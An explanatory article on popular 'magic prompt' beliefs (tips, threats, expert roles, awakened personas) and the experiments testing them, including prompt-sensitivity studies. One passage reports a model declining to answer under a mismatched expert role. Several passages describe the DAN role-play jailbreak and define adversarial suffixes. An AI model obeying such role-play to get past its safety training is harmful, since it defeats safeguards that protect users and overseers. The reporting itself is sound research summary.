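# Magic prompts and adversarial prompts: popular beliefs about special wording, and what experiments show

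## What do people mean by a magic prompt, and what does a prompt do?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, which includes the user's question and usually a lot of other text that the user never sees. People noticed early that the wording of a prompt affects the answer, and they began trading special wordings. The term "magic prompt" is used loosely for wording that supposedly gets much more out of a model than a plain request would. Researchers have found that some of these wordings have real effects, but many others have no reliable effect.

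One well-known belief is that ChatGPT gives better answers if the user offers it a tip. Late in 2023, a programmer who posts on X as thebes reported this effect after pretending that she would tip it. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* described this as the finding of "a new study". But as the blogger minimaxir (2024) pointed out, the test that went viral showed only that the answers were longer, and a longer answer can easily be worse.

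Another belief is that a secret phrase removes a chatbot's rules. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decline certain requests, and Reddit users responded with instructions telling it to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character who would decline nothing. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes a 22-year-old college student who used the character to get an opinion on Hitler, which ChatGPT would normally decline to give.

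The most ambitious belief is that the right text wakes a hidden self in a chatbot. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, addresses readers whose chatbot has picked a name for itself ("Nova" is common), said it is grateful for its new identity and told them they were among the first to understand. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, another 2025 LessWrong post, reports that some such users began with a "seed", a text that circulates online for this purpose.

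### Ability, permission and identity

The tipping belief is a claim about ability, that the model answers better when the prompt offers a tip. Anyone can test it by giving the model questions with known answers, with and without the tip, and marking the results. The DAN belief is a claim about permission, that the prompt gets the model to do something it would otherwise decline to do. This can also be tested fairly directly, though someone has to decide what counts as doing it. The awakening belief is a claim about identity, that a self already existed behind the ordinary assistant and the text let it out. This is much harder to test, because the obvious evidence is what the model writes about itself, and a text-writing program can produce such statements on request.

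People often treat these claims as one. BetaNews' *Meet DAN, ChatGPT's uncensored alter ego* describes the character as ChatGPT's "other personality" and reports that it answered yes when asked whether it wanted to be free of its filters. The article turns a trick for getting past refusals into a story about a prisoner. But a role-play that gets ChatGPT to swear shows only that it can swear under those conditions. It isn't evidence of a second personality, and it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

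Claims about ability reach the largest audience. In *I don't care about your magic prompts*, Goedecke describes a type of influencer who posts a supposedly perfect prompt for every occasion, with promises such as making the reader superhuman. He finds the genre silly but accepts that it has some basis, since small changes to a prompt can have surprisingly large effects on quality. The genre has persisted through several generations of models. In July 2026 the American radio host Kim Komando advertised an episode, *Two-word AI trick*, about two words that would make ChatGPT's answers "dramatically smarter".

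### When is a belief about wording magical?

Practitioners themselves use the language of magic. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI tools, compared prompting to casting spells that nobody understands. *A guide to prompting AI (for what it is worth)* dismisses many popular tips as "more magic ritual" than repeatable technique. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) objects to the label "dark magic", arguing that virtually every major advance in what models can do began with careful prompting experiments. That is surely too strong, given how much came from larger models and more training, but the paper is right that prompting can be tested even if it looks like magic.

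The anthropologist James Frazer, writing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, reduced magic to two principles. The law of similarity holds that like produces like, so a magician can bring about an effect by imitating it. In one of his examples, an ancient Hindu cure for jaundice, a priest tried to banish the patient's yellow colour into yellow birds and draw a healthy red from a red bull. The law of contagion holds that things once in contact go on affecting each other at a distance, which is why a sorcerer wants his victim's hair or nail clippings. Frazer thought both principles were mistaken because they assume that things associated in the mind are also connected in the world.

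Telling a model to act as the smartest person ever, in the hope of smart answers, follows Frazer's law of similarity. Promising it money because money motivates people roughly follows the same law. Copying a prompt with all its typos, because that exact text was present when something once went well, is closer to contagion. But a language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, so like does produce like in matters of style. A prompt in legal English, for example, tends to get legal English back. A resemblance between the words and the hoped-for effect is therefore not enough to show that a prompt is magical. The doubtful assumption is that wording that makes an answer sound clever will also make it correct.

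Modern definitions of magical thinking in psychology emphasize cause and effect. *The many manifestations of magical thinking* (Eddy, 2026), a review of 191 studies, uses the term for causal judgments that do not follow rational laws or known scientific principles. *Alexithymia Is a Key Mediator of the Relationship Between Magical Thinking* explicitly includes words among the things that people credit with such power. This definition needs some adjustment for chatbots, because a prompt affects a model's output through ordinary causation, and believing that wording matters does not contradict physics. Under a narrower definition that works for prompts, magical thinking means crediting words or acts with an effect for which there is neither a known mechanism nor good evidence.

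By that standard, a belief can be wrong or untested without being magical. For example, someone might think that putting a question under headings helps a model answer every part of it. Headings could plausibly have this effect, but perhaps nobody has measured it for the model in question, so the belief is a hypothesis. It becomes magical when the person treats it as established anyway, or explains away each failure by saying that the words were not quite right. Behaviour alone does not show which attitude a person has. Kuhn, in *The Powerful Role of Magical Beliefs in Our Everyday Thinking*, mentions students who perform rituals before exams while denying that the rituals have any effect, and many people who promise ChatGPT a tip are presumably in the same position.

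Some set phrases do have special effects, without any magic. *How to do things with prompts*, a 2024 post on the blog Making Science Public, recalls the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a wedding: when the right person pronounces a couple married, they are married. The words work because an institution gives them that effect. Software can have an equivalent called a trigger, an exact phrase that someone has built or trained a system to respond to in a special way. Belief in secret phrases is therefore not absurd in itself, but someone must have put the phrase there.

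The same post argues that most prompts are closer to ordinary requests, like asking someone to open a window. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026), a linguistic study, examined 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Over those two years, users became less polite and wrote in fragments more often. The biggest change, of 14.9 percentage points, was that fewer prompts spelled out the action the user wanted and more left the system to infer it. People choose which conversations to share, so these prompts may not represent how everyone types. Still, the change suggests that many users were finding they could get by with less explicit prompts, while some others were collecting magic ones.

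### From a prompt to the next word

Before a model can process a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives each token a number. The model puts these numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The fixed quantities in that arithmetic are the weights, typically billions of them, whose values come from training. What comes out at the far end is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

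p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The model adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next one until the answer is complete.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* gives an example of what this leads to. A model that has learned only to predict text may respond to the words "chili recipe" by beginning a recipe. It may just as well continue with "chowder recipe, corn recipe", because on the web those two words often appear in a list of links. The invented figures below show the kind of shift that follows when a few added words make a list less plausible.

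| Next token | After "chili recipe" | After "chili recipe, in full, with quantities:" |
|---|---|---|
| "chowder" | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "Ingredients" | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.15 |

At a temperature of 1, the same short prompt produces the list about six times in ten and the recipe about three times in ten. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely token. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "chowder" goes from twice as likely as "Ingredients" to four times as likely. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Researchers often choose zero for repeatability, as *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) did in an experiment that took its phrases about tipping from a social media post.

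The longer prompt changes which token is most likely, so it would change the answer at any temperature. An added phrase that lowered the probability of "chowder" only from 0.60 to 0.55 would not change the first token at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it would make a small difference that nobody could see by trying each prompt once.

Users normally see the words a model chooses but not their probabilities. To get the probabilities, minimaxir asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether a piece of writing needed no edits, allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers, and recorded the probability of "Yes". One story scored 95 out of 100. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable answer, a story that scored 55 would also have received a "Yes", so a user who saw only the replies couldn't have told the two apart.

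### Where the assistant and its refusals come from

The model in the chili example has only been pretrained. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, which does not make the model helpful or make it refuse anything.

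Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. After this training, the model usually responds as one particular character, the assistant. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model, among other things, to decline harmful requests. The model generates a refusal token by token, as it does any other text. When a request resembles those it learned to decline, the model gives high probability to the opening words of a polite refusal. Those probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so different wording can raise or lower them.

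Safety training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, but many users picture it as a filter on a neutral machine that would speak freely without it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) counts this picture among the folk theories of AI, the informal explanations that people use to make sense of a system. The model was not neutral before safety training either, because its training text had slants and gaps. The picture is partly true, because companies also run separate filters that check what goes into and comes out of the model, and an operator can switch those off without retraining. Lin's example of both layers is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its official app interrupts or overwrites answers on topics such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989, but some of the censorship is in the weights, and outside groups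 reduced it by training or editing them.

The company running a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. It may set the assistant's tone, its name or the subjects it should avoid. minimaxir found that instructions were much more effective there than in a user's message. A system prompt is still just more text for the model to condition on, so it shifts the probabilities of the model's output without changing its weights.

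### What a prompt can and cannot unlock

A prompt changes the temporary intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing the text, but not the model's stored weights, so a new conversation starts from the same weights as the last one. Lin compares the current text to a working memory of limited size. What a user wrote earlier affects the answer only while it remains in that text.

Some products can make a prompt seem to change a model's weights when it doesn't. A chatbot with a memory feature saves notes or past chats outside the model and inserts some of them into later prompts, so a persona that a user "woke" on Monday may return on Tuesday even though the weights haven't changed. A company may also use logged conversations to train a later model, but then the training run changes the weights, some time after the conversation ends.

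People use "unlocking" a model to mean several different things. One is getting good work from a model that gave poor work in response to a vague request. This happens every day, and the chili recipe is a small example. Another is changing the model permanently, which a prompt cannot do, though someone with access to the weights can. A third is bringing out another character. A prompt can do this because a model can speak in many voices, and the assistant is itself a voice that training made dominant. But a change of voice doesn't show whether any of those voices belongs to a hidden self.

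"Unlocking" a model can also mean getting past a refusal, which a prompt sometimes does. This is usually called jailbreaking, a term borrowed from phones. Vice compared what DAN's users were doing to jailbreaking an iPhone so that it will run unapproved apps. The comparison is inexact, because jailbreaking a phone makes a lasting change to its software and a prompt doesn't change the model. For language models, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training or other safeguards should prevent. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker finds by computer search and adds to a request to make a refusal less likely. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests on which a human or automatic judge decides that a jailbreak worked.

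## Do tips, threats and expert roles make a model more accurate?

Many popular prompt phrases, such as a promised tip, are meant to get a better answer without telling the model anything more about the task. Researchers have tested such phrases since at least 2022, when one of them produced a very large improvement.

### The early phrases, 2022 to 2024

That phrase was "Let's think step by step". Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, placed it at the start of the answer and let the model continue. They mainly used a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

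The phrase worked because it led the model to write out intermediate steps. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do very little if it answers at once. Suppose a baker fills three trays with 12 rolls each and then sells 20. To answer immediately that 16 are left, the model has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything. If it first writes "3 × 12 = 36", the 36 becomes part of the text it works from, and only the subtraction remains. Kojima and colleagues fed the written steps back to the model along with the question and then asked for the final answer. The phrase made little difference on two easier sets of arithmetic problems that don't need several steps, and it didn't help small models.

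They also compared 16 different openings on MultiArith, including some that had nothing to do with reasoning. A selection shows the range:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| No added phrase | 17.7 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |

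Other researchers then used computers to search for better wording. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a longer version of the step-by-step phrase that raised the MultiArith score to 82.0% on the same GPT-3 model. But the longer version did worse than the original on a different model and test. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that on GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2-L, the longer version scored 58.8% and the original 71.8%.

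Yang and colleagues had a language model propose instructions, scored each on a sample of problems, and showed the model the scores so that it could propose better instructions. The best one on GSM8K began with "Take a deep breath" and continued with a request for step-by-step work. It scored 80.2%, against 34.0% with no instruction. The calming words probably weren't the cause, because "Break this down." scored 79.9% without them.

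Asking a model to work step by step became less useful as models changed. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the step-by-step phrase made no difference to ChatGPT's average on 24 fairly simple tasks and cut GPT-4's from 80.75% to 59.72%. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), the second Prompting Science report from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found a small average gain for models without special training in reasoning. Reasoning models, which already work through a problem before answering, gained little or nothing and took longer.

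Li and colleagues mainly tested emotional appeals. They wrote 11 sentences to add to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career", and tried them on six models. In their summary, they report relative gains of 8% on the 24 simple tasks and 115% on tasks from a harder collection called BIG-Bench. But in the detailed results, with ordinary instructions and no worked examples, the average score on the simple tasks rose only from 51.65 to 51.98 with an appeal. It reached 55.24 only when they chose the best of the 11 sentences separately for each task, after seeing the results. Choosing the best of 11 scores will usually produce a gain even if the sentences have no effect.

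Both headline figures match averages of these best-of-11 gains. The 115% is the average of a 17% gain over ordinary instructions and a 213% gain over machine-written ones. The machine-written instructions had scored only 2.39 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. A rise of about five points therefore more than tripled their score. Results were more favourable in a separate study, where 106 participants rated GPT-4's open-ended answers 10.9% higher on average when the prompt included an emotional appeal.

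The tipping posts of late 2023 made the same kind of appeal with money. In 2024, the blogger who had objected that the viral test measured only length ran a stricter test. The blogger asked for a story of exactly 200 characters, offering rewards ranging from $500 to world peace or threatening penalties up to death. Most of the incentives produced no statistically clear change in the stories' lengths. In a second experiment, GPT-4 rated articles written under 100 combinations of rewards and threats, and the ratings showed no pattern. The blogger still suspected that tips worked but called the evidence inconclusive.

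### Tips and threats

In 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on the *All-In* podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and specified physical violence. He added that people feel weird about this and so don't discuss it, according to Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you*. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami* shows that he made the remark in light conversation, just after an interviewer described getting "sassy" with Gemini.

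The third Wharton report, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested threats and tips on five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. The questions came from two difficult multiple-choice exams. GPQA Diamond supplied 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the subject score 65%. MMLU-Pro, which gives ten options per question, supplied 100 engineering questions. Each model answered every question 25 times under each condition, at a temperature of 1.

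The baseline had no added text, and there were eight variations:

- a promised tip of $1,000
- a promised tip of a trillion dollars
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to report it to HR
- a threat to kick a puppy
- a statement that the question was very important to the user's career
- a story in which the model was an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and could earn a billion dollars
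- a mock email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it was right in all 100 of 100 trials

Each exam gave 40 comparisons with a baseline, from eight prompt variations on each of five models. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two of the 40 would look significant by chance even if the added text did nothing. Meincke and colleagues found five significant differences on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro. Five is not very far above two, particularly because all eight variations for a model share one baseline. If that baseline is unusually high or low, it can produce several differences at once. Ten is harder to explain by chance, so some of the prompts probably did affect some models. But 14 of the 15 differences came from the two Gemini models, and not all of them were improvements.

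Both Gemini models did much worse on MMLU-Pro with the mock email, because they tended to respond to the email instead of answering the question. The prompts generally had small effects on GPQA Diamond. For example, the career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by four percentage points.

The cancer story produced the one large gain, close to 10 percentage points on MMLU-Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the other four models showed a comparable gain. The sick mother and the billion dollars may have played no part in Gemini's improvement, because the prompt also told the model that it was an expert. In Wharton's next study, the same model gained almost as much from a plain expert role.

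Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than the averages. Some variations raised accuracy on a question by as much as 36 percentage points, and others lowered it by as much as 35. Small changes in wording can change the answer when a model is already close to choosing a different one, but chance also produces swings. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts with an identical prompt will differ by 36 points or more in about one of every 65 comparisons. GPQA Diamond alone allowed 7,920 comparisons (198 questions × 40), so some large swings were likely regardless of the prompts' wording. A user who adds a threat to one question and gets a better answer has much less evidence than a comparison of 25 attempts per prompt provides.

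Small tests of prompt wording can easily mislead, as research on rudeness shows. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that ChatGPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a gap of two questions on their 50-question test. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports a larger test of three models, in which most differences were not significant. In that test, neutral and very polite prompts generally did better than very rude ones, the opposite of the earlier result.

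Emotional statements by the user also do little to improve accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short expressions of six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, in front of questions from six exams. On GSM8K, a DeepSeek model scored 94.97% without an emotional expression and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. Accuracy on medical questions changed little when the user was "extremely angry" rather than "angry". Effects varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

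A threat can still make a newer model's answers worse. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) tested models on labelling details, such as a person's occupation, from a text. If the text didn't contain the information, the right label was "cannot determine". A one-sentence threat about evaluation made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna less likely to choose that label and more likely to supply memorised facts about a famous person, which were mostly true but not in the text.

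### Expert roles

AI companies have recommended giving their models roles. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, cites Google's advice to "assign a role", a template from Anthropic that casts the model as an expert tax analyst, and OpenAI's suggestion "You are a world-class Python developer." The reasoning is that text by experts is more often correct, so getting a model to write like an expert might also make its answers correct more often.

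Basil and colleagues tested role prompts on six models from OpenAI and Google, using the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 300 from MMLU-Pro. Each model again answered every question 25 times per condition. The roles included world-class experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

No expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained nothing significant from expert roles, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 points from the engineering role and similar or smaller amounts from four other roles.

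Roles that implied ignorance lowered accuracy more consistently. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse in the role of a layperson, a child or a toddler. An expert role in the wrong field could also cause problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given such a role, declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Following a role closely can therefore make a model less accurate, but an expert role can't add knowledge that the model didn't learn in training.

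In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested personas on six fairly small models to see which kinds of work they help or harm. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. The drop varied greatly by model. In a later comparison, matching expert personas lowered Mistral-7B's score from 59.8% to 58.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.4% to 46.3%.

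One example from Hu and colleagues asks for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the model correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3, so the probability is 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it wrongly counted nine such outcomes. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions about manner at the expense of recalling facts, but their accuracy scores alone can't confirm this.

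Personas did improve ratings for writing, role-play and extracting information from text, and a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts that one model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. The researchers then built PRISM, a small trained addition to a model that switches on persona-like behaviour only for requests where it seems likely to help. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM improved the ratings for written answers and left the MMLU score unchanged at 71.7%.

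### Style, effort and open-ended work

Defenders of tips and roles can fairly object that multiple-choice exams miss much of what people want from chatbots, such as thorough explanations or emails with the right tone. Lennart Meincke, who worked on both Wharton studies, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less than they used to for factual work but are "still immensely useful" for other purposes.

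Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested prompts about effort and rewards on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Three AI judges compared pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. If a change to the prompt made no difference, the text written with the changed prompt should win about half the time.

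Texts from models urged to do their best won 76.8% of the comparisons that had a winner, and texts from models called "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. To test rewards, Zhou and Ackerman had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, to work out how it ranked them. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat those for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models also wrote no better when told that winning would save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

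This supports part of the defenders' case. Asking for more effort can improve open-ended writing, but it works more like an ordinary instruction than a bribe. It also made the texts longer, with incident reports growing by about 66 words on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. But the essays also had deeper arguments and the translations read more fluently, so the judges weren't responding only to length.

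A model's statements about its own motivation are a poor guide to its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), an offer of money raised a small Mistral model's pre-task rating of its motivation from about 81 to 85, but its performance score fell from 5.11 to 5.01.

The most relevant test of roles uses real requests. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected chatbot conversations in which users had assigned a role, and rewrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without. They added requirements that software could check, such as an exact number of sentences or a forbidden word. An AI judge rated the expert depth of the answers, and three people checked a sample of its ratings. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points of its scale, for five of the eight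 models.

| Model | Expert depth | Exact instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

In one case, a model was asked for a way to use Python to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Its ordinary answer described a generic prediction program. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model addressed the shortage of positive cases in the data and warned that the fluids doctors give for sepsis can endanger brain-injured patients. The answer's depth rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

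After Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length, roles still increased depth and weakened instruction following. Answers with a role also tended to contain more unsupported statistics and names, apparently because they went into more detail. A role may therefore be useful for advice that a person will read critically, but unsuitable when a program needs the output in an exact format. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Expert roles made answers seem more expert and better structured but less readable and less direct, and they worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology.

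## Why does a small change of wording sometimes change the answer?

Tips, threats and roles rarely change a model's average accuracy by much, but they can change its answer to a particular question, as can a typo or a synonym. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for how much a model's answers change when the wording or layout changes but the meaning stays the same. Many false beliefs about prompts come from observing this effect. Someone who adds "please" to a question and gets a better answer may have seen a real effect of the word, but it is a mistake to expect it to help with other questions too.

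### Close calls

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, A and B, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. When there are only two options and the temperature is 1, the formula that turns scores into probabilities depends only on the gap between them:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(A) − z(B))))

The gap is 0.1, so A has a probability of 0.525. The user rewords the question without changing its meaning, and the new wording happens to move the gap by 0.3 in B's favour. The gap becomes −0.2 and A's probability falls to 0.45, so B becomes more likely. At temperature zero, the model would switch from always answering A to always answering B.

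If the gap had been 4, the same rewording would have reduced it to 3.7 and lowered A's probability from 0.982 to 0.976, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

Irrelevant words therefore mostly change the answer when the choice was already close. If they switch it from A to B, the new wording looks like a magic prompt when B is right, but does harm when A is right. Over many questions, an irrelevant phrase will usually correct some answers and spoil others, so average accuracy may barely change.

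Measurements on real models fit this explanation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times on small open models to study tiny rounding errors in the computers' arithmetic. The errors moved high and low scores by similar amounts, but they noticeably changed a token's probability only when that probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8. A given shift in a score has the same effect on the probability whether a rounding error or a change of wording caused it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also less affected by changes of style. We would expect this if better prompts produce wider gaps between the scores of right and wrong answers.

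It is less obvious why a synonym should move the scores at all. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the intermediate numbers that a model computes for two prompts with the same meaning. These started out almost identical and grew further apart from layer to layer. An image-recognition program that they also studied did roughly the opposite, and drew pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu derived an approximate limit on how far rewording can change the logarithm of an answer's probability:

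|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here Δh is the difference between the two sets of intermediate numbers, and g measures how steeply the log probability changes as those numbers change. A large difference allows a large change in the answer but doesn't guarantee one. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the two sets of numbers to match at one layer, which made the models less sensitive to rewording. The largest model they tested had only about 4 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to the models behind popular chatbots.

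### Layout and marking

The best-known figures on prompt sensitivity come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitalization, the punctuation after a label, or whether the options were marked (A) or [A]. They did this on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using prompts that contained worked examples. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 percentage points between two layouts.

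The median difference between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, smaller than that often-repeated figure. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Using a larger model or adding worked examples did not remove the problem. Layouts that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so a user who found a good layout had little reason to recommend it to people using a different model.

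Some of this sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly counted whichever valid option had the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared rigid marking of this kind with an AI judge that read what the model wrote, using seven models, six tests and 12 differently worded templates per test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under rigid marking, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with rigid marking and half a point with the AI judge.

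For example, a template might lead a model to begin with a sentence when the marking program searches for a letter, and the program can then miss a correct answer. Better programs avoid this. Hua and colleagues found that on a mathematics test where the marking program recognised equivalent expressions, its scores were about as stable as the AI judge's.

They concluded that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. This is convincing for average scores, but their own human evaluation shows that it doesn't hold for every question. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, the hard science exam that the Wharton researchers used to test tips and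 roles, the 12 templates agreed on only 52% of questions.

### Where to set the pass mark

A model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so researchers have to decide how often it must be right to pass. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of the Wharton reports, showed how much the results depend on this decision. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. The standard prompt told the model how to format its answer, and another version left that instruction out. The table shows how many percentage points the share of questions GPT-4o passed was above or below 25%, the score expected from guessing.

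| Correct answers needed to pass | With format instruction | Without format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 out of 100 | +5.1 | −3.5 |
| 90 out of 100 | +11.1 | +5.1 |
| 51 out of 100 | +21.7 | +20.7 |

With the format instruction, GPT-4o was not significantly better than guessing at the strictest pass mark, but clearly better at the other two. (The comparison at the strictest mark is harsh, because it assumes a program that guesses once per question and repeats its guess, which would pass 25% of the questions. A program that guessed afresh each time would pass almost none.) The instruction's effect also depended on the pass mark. It raised the score by almost nine points when the model had to be right every time, but made no significant difference when a majority was enough. A company that needs the same correct answer every time could reasonably call the instruction essential, while someone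 who asks several times and takes the most common answer could call it useless.

Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the two wordings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These differences are much too large to be luck over 100 independent attempts, unlike many of the swings on single questions in the tipping study. Yet across all the questions, GPT-4o did not do significantly better with either wording at any pass mark. Someone who tried only one of those two questions would have formed a firm belief about politeness that the other question contradicted.

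### Are newer models less sensitive?

Recent models are, on average, fairly steady when someone rewords an ordinary question, but they still lose accuracy when the prompt contains typing errors. Small changes of wording also still affect whether they meet some exact requirements. No study has repeated the 2023 experiments on the same tasks with the latest models, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

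Scores vary least with wording on tests that models have nearly mastered. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned an expert role and a detailed method, and another demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all of them, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. A model that is right this often probably finds two answers almost equally likely on very few questions. Two much weaker models, scoring around 60%, also showed no significant differences, though their results varied too much for Ku to rule out small ones.

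Rewording also made little difference to judgments with no single correct answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested which of two things a model would attend to first, such as an unframed watercolour in the rain or a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 reworded prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift.

Less tidy prompts reduce accuracy more. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. Some versions had typos, extra spaces or missing minor words, some had padding such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and some were paraphrases by GPT-4o. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type.

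| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

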